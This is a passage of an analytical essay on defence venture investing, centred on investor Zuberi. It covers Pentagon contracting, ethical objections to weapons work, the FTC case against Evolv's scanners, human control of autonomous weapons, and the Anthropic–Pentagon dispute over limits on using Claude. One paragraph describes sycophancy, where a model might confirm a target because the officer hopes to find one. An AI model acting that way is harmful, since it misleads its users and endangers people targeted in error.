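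Speed can also reduce competition, as recent Pentagon spending shows. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) counted 7,294 companies that received at least 90 per cent of their unclassified money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competing for it. Spending on them rose 57 per cent in fiscal 2025, to $97 billion. Most of that can't have gone to startups, because they receive so little in total.

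Zuberi's preference for fewer, larger contracts adds to this risk. Mullins notes that Anduril has bought nine companies since 2017. A startup that grows this way could eventually shut out newcomers, as Zuberi says the old contractors did. The Army promises its Anduril agreement won't replace competition on future programmes.

"Other transaction" agreements make it especially hard for the public to check any of this. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Barack Obama and encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many it had signed or which had led to production. Congress's auditors found in September 2025 that its records were still poor. The main public database of government contracts doesn't include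 the agreements, so the public has no good way to find out how many of the 7,400 from 2024 put working equipment in soldiers' hands.

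## Ethical objections and how far Zuberi answers them

Better contracts may bring back companies that avoided the Pentagon because it was a bad customer, but they won't persuade an engineer who thinks the work itself is wrong. Zuberi has said little that directly addresses this objection. Josh Wolfe has said more, and it's easy to mistake his views for Zuberi's.

### Helping to kill

The Google employees who wanted their company out of "the business of war" in 2018 objected to taking part at all. Zuberi comes closest to answering them when he says he wishes the industries he invests in did not need to exist. This is a lesser-evil argument that weapons are bad, but being defenceless would be worse because some people will attack others whatever engineers in California decide.

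A strict pacifist will reject this, and most other people will accept it for at least some weapons. But Zuberi's example, a device that finds guns and bombs at a door, makes the choice look easier than it is because the device protects people without hurting anyone. A missile protects people by killing other people, and the employees didn't want to help with that.

He also defends the people who would use the technology. On Building the Base, he said soldiers don't sign up because they want to make war. Some want help paying for their education, he said, and whatever their reasons, they are willing to fight for American values. He added that the United States isn't "out to just make war", though he could see why it might look that way from Pakistan, where his family still lives. He's probably right about most soldiers. But soldiers don't choose their wars, and even decent ones can act on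 bad orders or bad data, which is what worries an engineer who fears that software will pick out the wrong house.

Wolfe offers a better argument. He was the one who distinguished opposing war from being "pro-defense" on the Aviation Week podcast. Lux Capital also credits him as the sole author of its statement on Anduril, *A Serious Investment in a Serious Company*. In it, he argues that a strong defence deters attack, and that its value is "ultimately a moral one: to help reduce human suffering". Weapons that deter an attack need not be used to kill anyone.

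An engineer can't sell a missile for deterrence only, so anyone who supplies the armed forces has to expect their products to be used in war as well as for deterrence. By March 2026, according to SecurityWeek, the US military was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in systems involved in the war with Iran.

Wolfe also attributes technologists' reluctance partly to foreign information operations that stirred up moral outrage, but he offers no evidence for this in his statement. Even if foreign propagandists did encourage the protests, the employees could still have been right. Zuberi doesn't make this accusation in either podcast.

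### Misuse of military power

Someone who accepts that a country needs weapons can still distrust the people in charge of them. The Google employees who protested in 2026 feared mass surveillance as well as autonomous weapons.

Zuberi concedes that "there's corruption within the DOD" and complains that people who do "bad stuff" there don't answer for it. He thinks Americans who salute a uniform in an airport have come to assume that everything in the military is in order. He criticizes his own industry about as harshly, saying it failed to understand what its products did to elections and governments.

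Zuberi's remedy is a company-style board of directors overseeing executives who have more freedom. That might reduce waste, but it's an odd remedy for abuse of power, because freer executives could also start a bad surveillance programme more quickly.

Anne Neuberger, who became the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) after Edward Snowden leaked its surveillance secrets in 2013, has thought harder about this problem. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she writes that officials must ask whether a programme is wise as well as lawful, because the law always trails the technology. She adds that they must disclose enough for an informed citizen to judge that it respects the Constitution.

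Her example is data about Americans. The government isn't allowed to collect it in bulk, but it can legally use data from commercial brokers. A few analysts could never read millions of those records, but an AI system might search them all for patterns. This could happen without any corruption, so a campaign against corruption wouldn't stop it.

Zuberi wants companies to supply the Pentagon while others reform it. He doesn't say what a supplier should do in the years before those reforms happen, and he overlooks the possibility that refusing could help bring them about. Neuberger recalls that after Google cancelled its Maven work, the Pentagon went on a "listening tour" of the technology industry. She credits the tour with rebuilding trust and producing the department's first principles for responsible AI. Her account suggests that the protesters did more for reform than their critics acknowledge,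 though she is one former official and the Pentagon might have written some principles anyway.

Wolfe has more faith in the existing controls. He writes that Lux has seen military lawyers forbid special-operations troops from taking actions that would have made a mission succeed. That's reassuring if typical, but he gives no details that would let anyone check.

### Speed and exaggeration

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects to venture capital itself as a way to fund weapons. In an essay for Asia Times, she argues that investors have brought Silicon Valley's habits of speed, risk and overpromising into decisions about life and death.

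Her argument starts from how venture funds make money. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Nine fail completely and one grows thirtyfold, so the fund turns $100 million into $300 million, an excellent result. An army that had equipped ten units, each with a different company's product, would have nine units with useless equipment. Backing bold ideas that usually fail therefore works for investors but not for soldiers.

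A founder who needs one of those enormous successes also has a reason to promise a lot. Schwarz points out that nobody can verify a claim about what a weapon will do in a future war. She quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who told Congress he would "gladly accept more failure" in exchange for "more catastrophic success". She also says companies are testing and improving AI-enabled drones and targeting aids in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. People near the fighting are therefore the first exposed to these products' failures.

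Schwarz accepts that military buying may need modernising, and she doesn't claim that all startup weapons are useless. Her most dramatic example of overpromising is Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder went to prison. The case shows how far a founder can get before anyone checks, but not how often defence startups exaggerate. Testing in Ukraine is also harder to condemn than she suggests. A country under invasion may reasonably prefer an unfinished drone to none, provided its soldiers know it is unfinished.

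Some of Zuberi's own remarks support her. He told Building the Base that part of his job is to believe in a founder's vision before he fully understands it. He also said defence startups' technology was already "world class" compared with what the industry was using, and that the important question was whether the team knew how to sell. That is an investor's view, and a soldier would want to know who had tested the technology.

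The most obvious reply to Schwarz is that Zuberi prefers "responsible, ethical companies". The phrase comes from the podcast's written description and also appears in Zuberi's PitchBook profile, so it may well be from a standard biography. In the conversation, he never explains what makes a company ethical. He does prefer "mission driven" founders to "mercenary" ones, but a founder can sincerely believe in a mission and still exaggerate. Elizabeth Holmes, for example, talked about saving lives while exaggerating what Theranos's technology could do.

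Zuberi is much clearer about his duty to investors. He says the money belongs to "mothers and grandmothers in the Midwest" and that venture capitalists must give them a return. This duty might make him careful, because a public failure can ruin an investment. But another year of testing could make a product safer and also let a competitor win the contract. The investors' interests may then conflict with the soldiers', and Zuberi doesn't say which should come first.

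### Evolv and the claim to save lives

Zuberi did make one claim of this kind that outsiders can check. Talking about his early investment in gun and bomb detection, he said "my company is really saving lives". He didn't name the company, but the description fits Evolv, which makes AI-powered scanners that people walk through at schools, hospitals and stadiums. According to Lux's profile of Zuberi, he led the firm's investment in Evolv. TechIntelPro's *Evolv Appoints Henrik Kühl to Board as Independent Director* (2026) reports that he was among Evolv's original venture investors and left its board in February 2026 after 13 years with the company. The company said there had been no disagreement.

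In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. It also accused the company of making misleading claims that AI made the scanners more accurate and cheaper to run than metal detectors. Schools made up half of Evolv's business. The complaint describes scanners that flagged children's laptops, binders and water bottles, and missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student in October 2022.

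After the stabbing, school officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 per cent. If that means half of all harmless pupils set it off, a school of 1,000 would have to stop about 500 pupils every morning. At 30 seconds a bag, staff would spend more than four hours searching. A tired guard could easily wave through the one pupil with a knife, even though the scanner had detected it.

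The proposed settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect, how often they raise false alarms or how they compare with metal detectors. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted to bring the case, but Holyoak (2024) objected to the cancellation term in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv*.

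Evolv told the BBC that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Many customers stayed. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that schools, Disney and football stadiums were satisfied with the scanners and had found weapons with them. Rachel Greenstadt, a professor at NYU Tandon, called the gains real but saw "a big gap between the promises and the reality".

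Evolv's scanners may well have saved lives by finding guns at stadium gates and deterring some attackers. But to show that the investment saved lives, Evolv would need evidence that its scanners stopped more attacks than the metal detectors a school could have bought instead. The FTC's complaint was partly about that comparison.

The FTC brought its case against the company and didn't accuse Zuberi of anything. However, Evolv Technology (2022) asked its shareholders to elect him to a board term running until 2025, which covers most of the period when schools signed the contracts in question. He made his remark about saving lives around five months after the stabbing. He may not have known about the stabbing, since directors often hear bad news late. But if a director can be that confident about a product in American schools, where parents and journalists can find out what went wrong, buyers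 should be wary of similar confidence about a classified weapon.

### Human judgement and responsibility

School security and autonomous weapons both involve a trade-off between missing real threats and reacting to harmless ones. A school guard who stops the wrong pupil can look in the bag and apologise, but an autonomous weapon's attack on the wrong target can't be undone. This is one reason critics want a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack.

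Another objection concerns responsibility. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said in a lecture at Stanford that "humans are legal agents and machines are not" (Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*). A court can try a soldier who shoots a civilian. If software chooses the target, the commander may blame the programmer, who may blame the training data, and perhaps nobody is held responsible for the death.

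Keeping a person involved doesn't solve this if the person has no time to think. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Even if ten officers share the work, each has 36 seconds to decide whether the machine is right, and after it has been right a few hundred times, most people would start approving its answers without checking them.

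Neuberger also sees advantages in AI, writing that it can recognise patterns people miss, which could make strikes more precise and kill fewer bystanders. She says that US military doctrine doesn't require a human in the loop, though military culture strongly favours one, and that weapons without one go through extra reviews. Her case depends on how good those reviews are, since they would have to catch faults peculiar to AI, such as sycophancy, where a model changes its answers to please the user. A sycophantic model might confirm a target because the officer using it hopes to find one.

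Zuberi sets no standard for human control or testing in either podcast, and names no military use he would refuse. In his statement, Wolfe writes that Lux invested in Anduril partly to join the "ethical conversations" about how people use its technology, but he doesn't say what Lux would argue for in them.

Companies can be more specific than that. According to Fortune's *Term Sheet* (2019), Anduril's Interceptor, a drone that destroys other drones, did not target humans and needed an operator's explicit permission before each attack. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that such technologies are "very rarely used as intended". Anduril could indeed have changed the controls later, but critics can at least hold a company to a rule like this and notice if the next version drops it.

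An investor could ask for similar rules before putting money in. The company might have to say who approves an attack, publish or share the results of tests under jamming, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct why the system chose a target. This matters for Zuberi because he backed Applied Intuition, which now writes software for Mayhem 10, a small armed aircraft whose makers promise "operator oversight" without explaining it. Zuberi could have asked them to explain it, and may have done so privately.

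### May a supplier forbid some uses?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon combined these objections. The company was already a willing military supplier, but during contract talks in early 2026 it insisted that nobody use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". On 4 March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using the company's products in their operations (Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Rosen (2026), in *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls the designation unprecedented against an American company.

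The two phrases differ more than they seem to. If the law allows the government to buy Americans' data from brokers, and doctrine allows weapons without a human in the loop, then "any lawful use" could permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Neuberger thinks Anthropic "overreached" because voters can remove a government that fails to protect them, while a company has "zero accountability for protecting the nation". She thinks a company that finds the law too weak should ask Congress to change it. David Ulevitch, who runs a defence-minded fund at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Hoffman he couldn't imagine ever putting himself in Anthropic's position.

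The Pentagon official Emil Michael had a more practical worry. "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle," he said. A commander who has planned an operation around software needs to know that the supplier won't switch it off halfway through.

On the other side, dozens of former officials, officers, executives and scholars wrote to Congress in Anthropic's defence. They included a former director of the CIA, two former secretaries of the Navy and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Ulevitch's firm. In their letter, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), they argued that the government had used a power meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company for its safeguards. They warned that companies would now fear the same treatment, and that this was "not a marketplace any serious entrepreneur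 or investor can build around".

But the signatories asked Congress to write the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, and didn't want Anthropic to have the final say either. They agree with Neuberger that Congress should set the limits, but disagree about what a company may do until it acts.

It seems reasonable for a company to refuse to sell for certain purposes, as long as it says so before anyone depends on the product. The Pentagon can then buy from someone else. Anthropic met part of this condition by stating its limits openly, but Claude was already deep inside classified systems when the dispute broke out. Even so, the Pentagon could have ended the contract without punishing the company by telling other contractors to stop using Claude.

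Enforcing a supplier's limits is harder. If the supplier can't see how the military uses its model, it has to rely on the military to follow them, which is the problem Google's employees found with classified networks. But a supplier with enough access to enforce its limits also has something like the off switch that Michael feared.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the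 ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision settles whether a supplier is morally entitled to set limits.

Zuberi did not sign the letter to Congress, and what he said on Building the Base in 2023 could support either side. If the country needs a "wartime stance", the Pentagon has a strong claim to reliable suppliers. But if its officials do "bad stuff" and don't answer for it, a supplier has good reason to want some limits in the contract.
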